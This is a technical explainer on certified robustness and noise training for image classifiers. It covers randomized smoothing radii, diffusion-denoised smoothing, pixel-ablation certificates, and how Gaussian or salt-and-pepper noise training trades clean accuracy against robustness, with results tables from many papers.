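The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula for R. In the frog example, at least Φ(2.33 − 2) ≈ 63% of the votes still go to "frog" after an attack of length 1.

This has the same form as the half-space formula, with 1 − p_A as the error rate, but here the distance is a guaranteed minimum. No better guarantee is possible from p_A alone, because for any longer δ the vote would change for some base classifier with the same p_A. A particular network may still be robust to much larger perturbations. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which the vote is the same for every input, yet the formula gives a radius close to zero.

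### Why the base classifier needs noise training

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but the radius is useful only if f usually classifies noisy images correctly. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared certified accuracy with and without noise training, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

| Base classifier | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 1.0 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 |
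|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with noise | 52% | 39% | 59% | 45% |
| Trained on clean images | 4% | 0% | 7% | 3% |

Without noise training, the majority vote on CIFAR-10 was right for only about 10% of images, no better than guessing.

Cohen and colleagues also explain why ordinary noise training suits this purpose. Let q be the probability that the network gives to the correct class of a noisy copy. Because the logarithm is concave,

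log E[q] ≥ E[log q]

Training with cross-entropy raises the right-hand side, and so raises a lower bound on the average probability of the correct class. This average is a smooth approximation of the share of votes for that class.

Their recipe adds noise of a single strength to every training image. This often worked badly in the experiments on corruptions, but σ-overfitting does little harm here because f receives only images with noise of the same strength at test time. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell when the training and test strengths differed, and training on weaker noise seemed worse than training on stronger noise.

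In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to make noise training unnecessary. They approximate the network's features as linear around the image, calculate how noise would spread through them, and sample from the resulting distribution of class probabilities. This avoids thousands of passes through the network and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices. But the linear approximation assumes small noise, which is not what smoothing uses. The sampling step gives a bound for the approximate model, so unlike the original theorem's guarantee, this one holds for the real network only where the approximation is good enough.

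### Choosing the noise strength

A larger σ allows larger radii but makes the noisy images harder to classify. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images. The r = 0 column gives the accuracy of the majority vote without an attack.

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | Largest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
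| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% | 3.81 |

The zeros come from the limited number of samples, not from the network. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the 99.9% lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.81σ. Adding samples raises this limit very slowly. A radius of 4σ needs about 220,000 copies that all get the same label, and 5σ needs about 24 million.

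### Training for larger radii

Several methods train the network to get the vote right, not only to classify single noisy copies accurately. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which combines noise training with adversarial training. It searches for a change to the image that misleads the smoothed classifier, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the changed image.

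Jeong and Shin's consistency method (2020) needs no adversarial attack during training. It adds a loss term that penalizes predictions that vary under noise around each image or are spread evenly over the classes. MACER, also from 2020, trains directly for a larger certified radius. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at r = 0.5 is 43% for plain noise training, 57.6% for SmoothAdv, 58.1% for the consistency method and 59% for MACER.

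Adversarial training can also help newer architectures. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) applies Lecuyer and colleagues' approach to a very small transformer on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised its certified accuracy by 8.3 points at an attack size of 0.05 and by 10.7 points at 0.10. At 0.20, certified accuracy was zero with or without adversarial training.

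Some of this progress depends on how researchers measure it. Many papers report the average certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large average. They also found that existing training methods raise the average while consistently making the model less robust on hard images. They matched or beat the best published average on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius is more informative, but a classifier that always answers "frog" would still certify every frog at any radius because its answer never changes. Certified accuracy is therefore best reported alongside accuracy at r = 0.

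### Placing a denoiser in front

A program can also remove the noise before classification, so that the classifier itself needs no noise training. Salman and colleagues call this denoised smoothing. Their base classifier is

f(x + n) = h(D(x + n))

where D is a network that removes noise and h is an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because it allows any f, including one made of two networks. Salman and colleagues trained D so that h would give the same label to the denoised image as to the clean one. On ImageNet at r = 0.5, this raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%, still well below the 52% for noise training. A version that needed no access to the classifier's weights reached 31%, and Salman and colleagues used this approach to protect four commercial image-recognition services.

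The denoiser was the weak part, and diffusion models later supplied much better ones. These image generators learn to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths from images of the form √αₜ x + √(1 − αₜ) n, where αₜ falls as the step number t rises. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier:

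1. Add Gaussian noise of strength σ to the image.
2. Find the step t at which σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ, so that the diffusion model expects noise of this strength.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √αₜ and run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate, and repeat with fresh noise to collect the votes.

Diffusion models normally remove noise over hundreds of small steps, but a single step gave higher accuracy here. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the model has all the available information about the image at the first step, and that the new noise added in later steps can only remove some of it.

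The method reached 71.1% on ImageNet at r = 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method, without training any new network. It lost this advantage at large radii, reaching 13.1% at r = 3.0 compared with 20% for SmoothAdv. The comparison also favours the newer method because that method used a classifier with 305 million parameters and a diffusion model with 552 million, many times the size of a ResNet-50. The method still depends on noise training, since the diffusion model was trained on noisy images. But one diffusion model works for every σ, whereas a noise-trained classifier usually needs separate training for each.

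Noise training and denoising can also be combined. *DiffSmooth* (2023) puts diffusion denoising in front of a noise-trained ResNet-50 and averages over a second, smaller round of noise. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at r = 1.5 from 25.4% to 36.8%. With a large noise-trained transformer, it reached 77.2% at r = 0.5 and 53.0% at r = 1.5.

### The highest certified accuracies

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved the classifier that follows the denoiser. A diffusion model never estimates the noise perfectly, and the error, multiplied by σ, remains in the image. They searched for the noise draws whose errors most misled the classifier, and fine-tuned it on the resulting images. The first table compares their ImageNet results with earlier ones, including *DensePure* (2022), which denoises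 each noisy copy several times and takes a vote.

| ImageNet | r = 0.5 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen) | 49% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Consistency loss | 50% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| SmoothAdv | 56% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini) | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| *DensePure* | 77.8% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

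Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their figures have a standard error of four to five points and the order of the last two rows is uncertain. Their classifier was also less than a third the size of the one Carlini and colleagues used.

On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the radius. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model as the classifier itself. The model estimates how probable the noisy image is under each class and predicts the class with the highest estimate.

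| CIFAR-10 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (Carlini) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Diffusion model as classifier (Chen) | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Here too, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues. When they fine-tuned the same small network with ordinary random noise, it scored 57.0% at r = 0.5 and 42.8% at r = 1.0. The search for misleading noise therefore accounts for about four to six points.

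Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, returned to a single noise-trained network. They first trained it without labels to produce similar features for the same image at neighbouring noise strengths, and different features for different images. They then fine-tuned it on labelled noisy images. On ImageNet, the network improved on Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy by 5.3% on average and took about 85 times less computation to run. A single network can therefore achieve strong results without a separate denoiser, provided that its noise training is more structured than in the original recipe.

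### Guarantees against few-pixel changes

A Gaussian certificate is almost useless against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. Turning one colour pixel from black to white moves an image by √3 ≈ 1.73, more than the radius of 1.16 in the frog example. A guarantee against these attacks needs noise that destroys whole pixels.

Lee and colleagues developed such a certificate in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). Their noise keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with another value at random. On MNIST's handwritten digits, this noise consistently gave better certificates against changes to a few pixels than a calculation based on Gaussian noise.

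Levine and Feizi delete pixels instead, in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019). Each copy keeps k of the image's d pixels, chosen at random, and the classifier votes on many such copies. If an attacker changes m pixels, a copy's vote can change only if at least one of them is among the k that remain. The probability of this is

Δ = 1 − C(d − m, k)/C(d, k)

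where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The attack can therefore take away at most a share Δ of the votes, and the majority is safe if p_A > ½ + Δ.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. If each copy keeps 25 of them, changing ten pixels gives Δ ≈ 0.22. A class with more than 72% of the votes is then safe against any ten-pixel attack. Attacks of that size left an ordinary network with 2.2% accuracy. With 25 changed pixels, Δ is 0.46 and the class needs more than 96% of the votes. For this case, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports that the network classified 68.3% of images correctly from 25 pixels each, and that 13.3% of images had a certificate. With 50 pixels per copy, accuracy rose to 74.7%, but Δ was 0.72 and no image could be certified.

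The same counting argument applies to salt-and-pepper noise if the program replaces whole pixels. An altered pixel has no effect when the noise replaces it, and the noise replaces all m altered pixels with probability pᵐ. A certificate is possible only if pᵐ is above ½, so p must exceed 0.5 for one altered pixel and about 0.93 for ten. Ordinary salt-and-pepper training at p = 0.1 is far too weak for a certificate. At the values of p that a certificate requires, deleting pixels makes recognition easier than replacing them with salt and pepper, because a deleted pixel can carry a mark that no real pixel has, while salt and pepper can look like real white and black pixels.

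### Cost, certainty and the choice of norm

Certification is slow because every image needs thousands of passes through the network. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. At that rate, the 50,000 validation images would take about 1,500 hours. Diffusion models make certification slower still, and Lei and colleagues report up to 52 minutes for a single image with *DensePure*. Prediction without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was right on 65% of ImageNet images, though it abstained on 12%. An attacker can cause more abstentions by moving an image close to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

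*RRISE* (2026) reduces the computation by training a second network to predict the vote counts in one pass. It then lowers the predictions by a safety margin calculated from other images. The margin is valid on average over similar images, so the guarantee is weaker than one based on a fresh count for each image.

Sampling also leaves a small chance of a false certificate, at most 0.1% per image in the usual setting. *LipNeXt* (2026), which favours deterministic guarantees, argues that this chance rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that greater confidence would require far more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated, because with 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering the chance of a false certificate to one in a billion reduces the largest radius only from 3.81σ to about 3.53σ.

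The dependence on Euclidean length is harder to avoid. An attack that changes each of d values by at most ε can have a length of ε√d, so a Euclidean radius R protects only against ε = R/√d. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger Euclidean guarantee is possible, so Gaussian votes alone can't justify a larger ε either. For R = 1.16, the guaranteed ε is about 5.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.76/255 on a 224 × 224 image. More generally, for an ℓp limit with p above 2, the guarantee covers attacks up to size R/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

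Higher resolution can partly make up for this. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can tolerate twice the σ. Doubling σ doubles R, which keeps ε the same. But most tests use σ between 0.25 and 1.0 for both small and large images. At ImageNet size, an attack limit of 2/255 per value requires a Euclidean radius of 3.04, near the end of the table above, where the best certified accuracies are below 30%. A limit of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.09, which 100,000 votes cannot certify even at σ = 1.0.

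## How much clean accuracy does noise training cost, and what reduces the cost?

Training with mild noise usually lowers an image classifier's clean accuracy by zero to three percentage points, while strong noise on every training image can lower it far more. Randomised smoothing can hardly avoid this drop because its classifier also receives noisy images at test time. The drop is easier to avoid in a network that classifies images without adding noise to them. Networks that also train on clean images lose less accuracy, and a few training recipes give slightly better clean accuracy than ordinary training.

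### The size of the cost

Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained four networks with Gaussian noise on every image, drawing σ for each image between zero and a maximum. The table gives the networks' clean accuracy.

| Network and dataset | Maximum σ | Ordinary training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 96.2% | 94.1% |
| Shake-Shake, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 96.8% | 94.6% |
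| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 76.4% | 75.6% |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | 0.1 | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | 0.2 | 78.6% | 78.1% |

The Wide ResNet's loss of 2.1 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 means that it makes about 55% more errors (an error rate of 5.9% instead of 3.8%).

For the first three networks, these are also the smallest losses that Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found with whole-image noise. They tried maximum noise strengths from 0.1 to 2.0 and looked for the most robust network above a minimum clean accuracy, such as 96.5% for the Wide ResNet. When no network reached the minimum, they reported the one with the highest clean accuracy, which was trained with the weakest noise.

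The same σ lowers clean accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, probably because an object in a 32 × 32 image covers far fewer pixels, which gives the network fewer values to average the noise over. The training recipe also affects how much accuracy is lost. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost only 0.2 points with σ = 0.5, but they fine-tuned an already trained network and left half of each batch clean.

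Training with noise can reduce clean accuracy more when a task depends on small details. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues also trained a network to find objects in COCO, a set of images of everyday scenes, using noise with σ up to 1.0. Its mean average precision on clean images, a score for finding and locating objects correctly, fell from 33.2 to 29.3. The score fell by 16% for small objects and 9% for large ones, as one would expect if the network had lost fine detail.

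### Strength and noisy share

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, varying the noise strength and the share of noisy training data. They averaged the results of ten networks for each setting, so the small differences in clean accuracy are more reliable than in most studies.

With ordinary training, the network correctly classified only about 25% of test images with salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.2. Adding the same noise to 10 to 20% of the training images raised accuracy on the noisy test images to about 91%. Clean accuracy fell from around 92% to about 91% as the share of noisy training images grew. At p = 0.05, clean accuracy stayed at around 92%.

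A network can do as well with a fifth of the pixels missing as on clean images. This is plausible because black and white specks usually stand out from their untouched neighbours, and Hosseini and colleagues' network handled far more missing values.

With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, clean accuracy was fairly stable, but at σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5 it fell as the share of noisy training data rose. The strongest Gaussian noise in the study moves an image more than twice as far from the original as the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, so the results don't prove that Gaussian noise inherently reduces clean accuracy more. The salt-and-pepper levels may also be twice as high as those listed, because one caption gives the mild level as p = 0.1 instead of 0.05.

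The main limitation is that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network only on clean images and on the same noise it had trained on. The 91% result therefore doesn't show how well the network would handle other types or strengths of noise. They describe a small amount of noise as a regulariser that improves generalisation, but they report no gain on clean images. A simpler explanation is that a few thousand noisy images were enough for the network to learn to handle one particular noise.

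### A two-feature example

A classifier with only two inputs shows why robustness to noise can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and each image has a coarse feature and a fine one:

- The coarse feature has mean +1 or −1, matching the label, and standard deviation 1.
- The fine feature has mean +0.2 or −0.2 and standard deviation 0.1.

The fine feature is weaker but more reliable. Its mean is two standard deviations from zero, so its sign alone gives the right label 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the coarse feature.

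A linear classifier adds up the two features with weights w and predicts the sign of the result. If a feature has mean ±μᵢ and variance vᵢ, and the noise adds variance σ², the best weights are

wᵢ ∝ μᵢ / (vᵢ + σ²)

Without noise, the weights are 1/1 = 1 for the coarse feature and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the fine one. Noise with σ = 0.5 raises the variances to 1.25 and 0.26, which lowers the weights to 0.80 and 0.77. The fine feature's weight falls much further because the noise's standard deviation is five times the fine feature's but only half the coarse feature's.

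| Classifier | Fine weight ÷ coarse weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 20 | 98.7% | 68.7% |
| Trained with noise on every image | 0.96 | 88.2% | 83.6% |
| Trained with noise on half the images | 1.7 | 90.6% | 82.9% |
| Different weights for clean and noisy images | 20 or 0.96 | 98.7% | 83.6% |

Training with noise on every image raises accuracy by 15 points on noisy images and lowers it by 10 points on clean ones. Leaving half of the images clean helps this classifier only a little, because it still has to use the same weights for every image. For the third row, we assume training with squared error, which uses the average noise variance of the clean and noisy halves.

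As σ grows further, the weights approach the class means, 1 and 0.2, and clean accuracy levels off at 85.1%. The classifier then assigns each image to the class whose average it most resembles. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues found the same behaviour in neural networks (*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, 2026). They trained small networks on digits, Japanese characters and clothing, replacing each pixel with probability p by a random shade of grey. At p = 0.8, when the training images looked almost like static, the networks still classified roughly 70% or more of the clean test images correctly. At around p = 0.9, they were as accurate as a classifier that only compares each image with the class averages.

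Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived this result for very wide networks trained with squared error. Under heavy noise, the part of the output for class i that depends on the image is proportional to

(1 − p) · (N/C) · (1/d) Σₖ xₖ (x̄ᵢₖ − x̄ₖ)

N is the number of training images, C the number of classes and d the number of pixels. x̄ᵢₖ is the average clean value of pixel k in class i, and x̄ₖ is its average over all classes. The output also contains a random background, but this background grows only with the square root of the number of images per class, so more data makes the class averages easier to recover. The network's depth and the exact noise distribution change only the constants.

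At its most extreme, noise training makes a network lose everything except the class averages. Tahmassebpur and colleagues also found that the best noise strength for training was close to the strength in the test, so little or no noise was best for clean test images.

### Is the cost inherent?

The classifier in the last row of the two-feature table loses no clean accuracy because it can tell clean images from noisy ones and use the fine feature only when that feature is reliable. A linear classifier can't do this, but a flexible network could in principle estimate the noise and adjust its features.

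A network should be able to estimate the noise level in a real image easily. If it could separate the noise from the picture, its estimate of σ from 3,072 independent noise values would typically be off by only about 1.3%. Texture makes that separation harder, but most photographs also have smooth areas, such as sky, where noise is obvious.

The network needs clean images during training to learn this. If every training image has noise of the same strength, using fine detail in clean images never lowers the training loss. This would explain why half-batch mixing helped clean accuracy in Kireev and colleagues' experiment.

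The evidence on network size is less clear. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) gives two reasons why noise training lowers clean accuracy. One is that the network has to stay nearly constant around each image but still change between images, which small networks can't do. The other is σ-overfitting. In the paper's experiments with σ = 0.055, larger networks made slightly fewer errors on noisy training images but more errors on clean test images, so σ-overfitting mattered more than limited network size.

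Gontijo Lopes and colleagues varied σ, which should reduce this overfitting. Their larger ImageNet network lost no measurable clean accuracy at a maximum σ of 0.1, but both CIFAR-10 networks lost about two points. Greater capacity may be necessary to avoid the loss, but it clearly isn't enough when the training recipe does little to make the network use it.

### Noise in patches

Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square of the training image, which leaves clean detail in most images. On CIFAR-10, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues used squares 25 pixels wide that could extend beyond the image's edge and covered about 40% of the image on average. Leaving the rest clean allowed much stronger noise, with σ up to 1.0 instead of 0.1.

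The next table compares adding noise to patches with adding it to the whole image. The mCE scores for CIFAR-10 are relative to the ordinary Wide ResNet, and those for ImageNet are relative to AlexNet, so scores are comparable only within a dataset.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 96.2% | 100 | 100 |
| Wide ResNet, whole image | 94.1% | 88.7 | 99.5 |
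| Wide ResNet, patches | 96.6% | 79.7 | 85.8 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.4% | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, whole image | 75.6% | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, patches | 76.0% | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-200, ordinary | 78.6% | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-200, whole image | 78.7% | 65.8 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-200, patches | 78.7% | 60.4 | 63.4 |

Noise patches gave a lower mCE than whole-image noise for every network, and on CIFAR-10 they also improved clean accuracy. ResNet-50 still lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy, perhaps partly because the selection rule was to choose the most robust network with at least 76.0% clean accuracy.

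Patches also improved object detection, raising the score on clean COCO images from 33.2 to 34.2, whereas whole-image noise lowered it to 29.3. On images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, both methods scored 26.1, compared with 11.6 for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues' tests showed that patches help less against corruptions unlike noise.

Gontijo Lopes and colleagues also added patch noise to a stronger recipe, AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of image alterations. This raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 77.0% to 77.3% and lowered its mCE from 67.4 to 65.6.

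### Consistency losses

A different approach is to use labels only for clean images and ask the network to give similar answers for noisy copies:

L(f(x), y) + λ D( q(x) ‖ q(x + n) )

Here q(x) and q(x + n) are the class probabilities that the network gives to the clean and noisy images. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the noisy image's probabilities are from the clean image's, and λ is the weight of this term. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) introduced the method after finding that ordinary Gaussian noise training fitted an image-ranking task less well. For weak noise, the second term penalizes the network's slopes, like the penalty derived earlier for cross-entropy.

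In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared stability training with noise augmentation on 200 ImageNet classes. They trained an 18-layer network on clean images for 30 epochs, then for ten more with one of the two methods. When they put noise on every image, augmentation did better than stability training around σ = 0.05, the strength they considered realistic, but worse at other strengths. With badly chosen settings, augmentation also made the network lose much of what it had learned from clean images.

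Leaving half of the images clean reduced this forgetting but also lowered accuracy at σ = 0.05. Stability training was much less sensitive to its settings, which helps when the noise level of the test images is unknown, but it processes each image twice and needs more memory.

*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) drew σ at random for each noisy copy, up to 0.2 on CIFAR and 0.6 on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives results for an 18-layer residual network. Noisy accuracy is the average over noise corruptions other than Gaussian.

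| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.3% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10, noise only | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 75.8% | 30.6% |
| CIFAR-100, noise only | 67.8% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 72.8% | 68.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 59.1% | 24.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, noise only | 51.3% | 37.3% |
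| Tiny ImageNet, consistency | 56.0% | 39.5% |

Plain noise training lowers clean accuracy about three times as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, although the image size and noise strength are the same. Telling 100 classes apart probably depends more on fine detail than telling 10 apart. The consistency loss recovered 60% to 74% of the drop in clean accuracy and also improved accuracy on noisy images.

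This comparison exaggerates the effect of the consistency term. The noise-only networks trained entirely on noisy images, while the others also learned the labels from clean ones, so some of the gain could come from including clean images. A comparison with half-batch mixing at the same noise strengths would separate the two effects, but Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis didn't include one.

Their results on other architectures support the idea that a network's capacity affects how much clean accuracy it loses. On CIFAR-100, the consistency loss lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points for the ordinary 18-layer network and 2.6 points for a DenseNet. A wider 18-layer network scored 75.3% with or without the loss, and became much more robust with it. Combining the loss with AugMix raised the wide network's clean accuracy to 77.6%, slightly above the 77.0% for AugMix alone.

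### Separate normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch's mean signal, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time, it replaces the batch statistics with averages stored during training. Noise changes the distribution of the signals, so averages collected from a mixture of clean and noisy images may not suit either kind.

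*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for adversarial ones. Both kinds of images share all other weights. At test time, the network uses only the main set. The auxiliary set adds little to the network's size, about 0.5% for one large model.

*Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?* (Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk, 2020) applied the same idea to other altered images, including ones with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2. A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 93.2% clean accuracy with ordinary normalisation and 95.2% with separate normalisation layers.

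Most of this two-point gain may come from Cutout rather than normalisation. The images for the main layers had Cutout's blank squares, and Cutout alone gave 94.9%. The gain over that fairer baseline is only 0.3 points. The network scored 93.8% without noise or Cutout, so the noise originally lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Merchant and colleagues tested the method with RandAugment, which applies random alterations such as rotation and changes of colour. Reserving the main layers for unaltered images reduced accuracy by 1.6 points, perhaps because the network overfitted to them. When they applied Cutout to those images, accuracy rose by 0.5 points instead of falling. About 0.3 points of that gain came from adding the Cutout images, and only 0.2 from separating the layers. Separate averages brought no benefit without separate scales and shifts.

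The method can also lose much of the robustness it was meant to preserve. With the main layers, the average error on CIFAR-10-C was 19.1%, compared with 15.9% for RandAugment and ordinary normalisation. The main layers treat every image as if it were clean, as when using the clean weights for all images in the two-feature example. Averaging the predictions from both sets of layers recovered the robustness and kept the better clean accuracy, but it requires two passes through the network. Merchant and colleagues don't report corruption errors for the version with Gaussian noise, so it is unclear how much robustness to noise the 95.2% network retained.

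Vision transformers usually normalise each image separately and have no batch statistics to split, so this remedy doesn't carry over to them directly.

### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

Wiemann and colleagues separate clean and noisy images in time. In their July 2026 paper, the network trains on clean images for five epochs and then on noisy ones for one. (Their count of 20 noisy epochs in 100 suggests one in five instead of one in six.)

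Switching to noisy images makes the gradient much larger, which can undo earlier progress. During a noisy epoch, the program therefore multiplies each gradient by

0.4 × (average length of the gradient in the last clean epoch) / (length of the current gradient)

Each noisy update uses a gradient 40% as long as a typical clean gradient, before the optimiser applies its learning rate. The method needs no extra passes through the network.

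They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 vision transformer on ImageNet. The table gives the error on clean images with standard errors from five runs.

| Network | No noise | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 25.7 ± 0.3% | 24.9 ± 0.3% | 24.8 ± 0.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 25.8 ± 0.1% | 25.5 ± 0.2% | 25.1 ± 0.2% |
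| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 20.1 ± 0.3% | 19.5 ± 0.2% | 20.0 ± 0.2% |

Noise training reduced the clean error in every row. ResNet-50's improvement with salt-and-pepper noise is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The transformer's improvement with Gaussian noise is only 1.7 times its standard error. But the same two combinations of model and noise also reduced the clean error by between 0.1 and 0.9 points when Wiemann and colleagues added the noise to four other training methods, which makes both results more convincing.

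The schedule matters a great deal. The next table shows how results on CIFAR-100 changed with the number of noisy epochs. The corrupted error is an average over CIFAR-100-C.

| Noisy epochs out of 100 | Gaussian, clean error | Gaussian, corrupted error | Salt-and-pepper, clean error | Salt-and-pepper, corrupted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7% | 52.6% | 25.7% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 24.9% | 47.5% | 25.4% | 51.3% |
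| 20 | 25.0% | 46.3% | 24.9% | 50.4% |
| 33 | 26.0% | 43.9% | 25.3% | 49.0% |
| 50 | 28.3% | 42.3% | 25.3% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 56.0% |

Adding noise in every epoch raised the clean error to 42–43%, and with salt-and-pepper noise the network got worse even on corrupted images. Adding noise only occasionally improved results on both clean and corrupted images, but the best number of noisy epochs differed between them. With Gaussian noise, 10 to 20 noisy epochs were best for clean images and 50 were best for corrupted ones.

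Rescaling the gradients involves a similar tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. With Gaussian noise, raising the factor from 0.4 to 2.0 increased the clean error from 24.9% to 26.9% and reduced the corrupted error from 47.5% to 43.5%. Without rescaling, the errors were 27.6% and 43.1%. The method thus reduces the loss of clean accuracy partly by limiting the noise's influence, which also sacrifices some robustness.

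Wiemann and colleagues believe that noisy epochs push the network out of narrow minima of the loss, where it has overfitted, and that clean epochs keep it from forgetting fine detail. Their explanation of the clean epochs is consistent with the other remedies. But their experiments don't show that alternation is necessary. They compared it with schedules that switch once between clean and noisy images or reduce the noise gradually, but not with batches in which a fifth of the images are noisy. Such batches would contain the same amount of noise without the sudden changes in gradient that require rescaling.

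The paper's mCE scores for ImageNet-C are useful only for comparisons within the paper, because its evaluation evidently differs from those in other studies. The paper reports 89.1 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 87.3 for the one trained with salt-and-pepper noise, and describes these as error percentages. An ordinary ResNet-50 usually has an AlexNet-scaled score of about 75 to 78 and a plain average error of about 58 to 61%, so the reported scores match neither scale. Even at the mildest severity, the reported error is 82.6%, for a network that makes 25.8% errors on clean images.

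### Which noise suits which architecture?

Wiemann and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks benefit more from salt-and-pepper noise and transformers more from Gaussian noise. They argue that salt-and-pepper noise disrupts the small groups of pixels that convolutional networks rely on too much. The saliency and attention maps discussed earlier are weak evidence for this explanation and for their explanation of why transformers benefit more from Gaussian noise, but the error rates on ImageNet mostly fit their conclusion.

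The wrong noise could also increase error. Salt-and-pepper noise raised the transformer's clean error from 19.9% to 20.3% when combined with Cutout. The increase was 0.2 points with either sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, or VIPAug, which alters the phases of the waves that make up an image. Gaussian noise combined with Cutout barely changed ResNet-50's clean error, but raised its error on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, from 61.6% to 62.5%.

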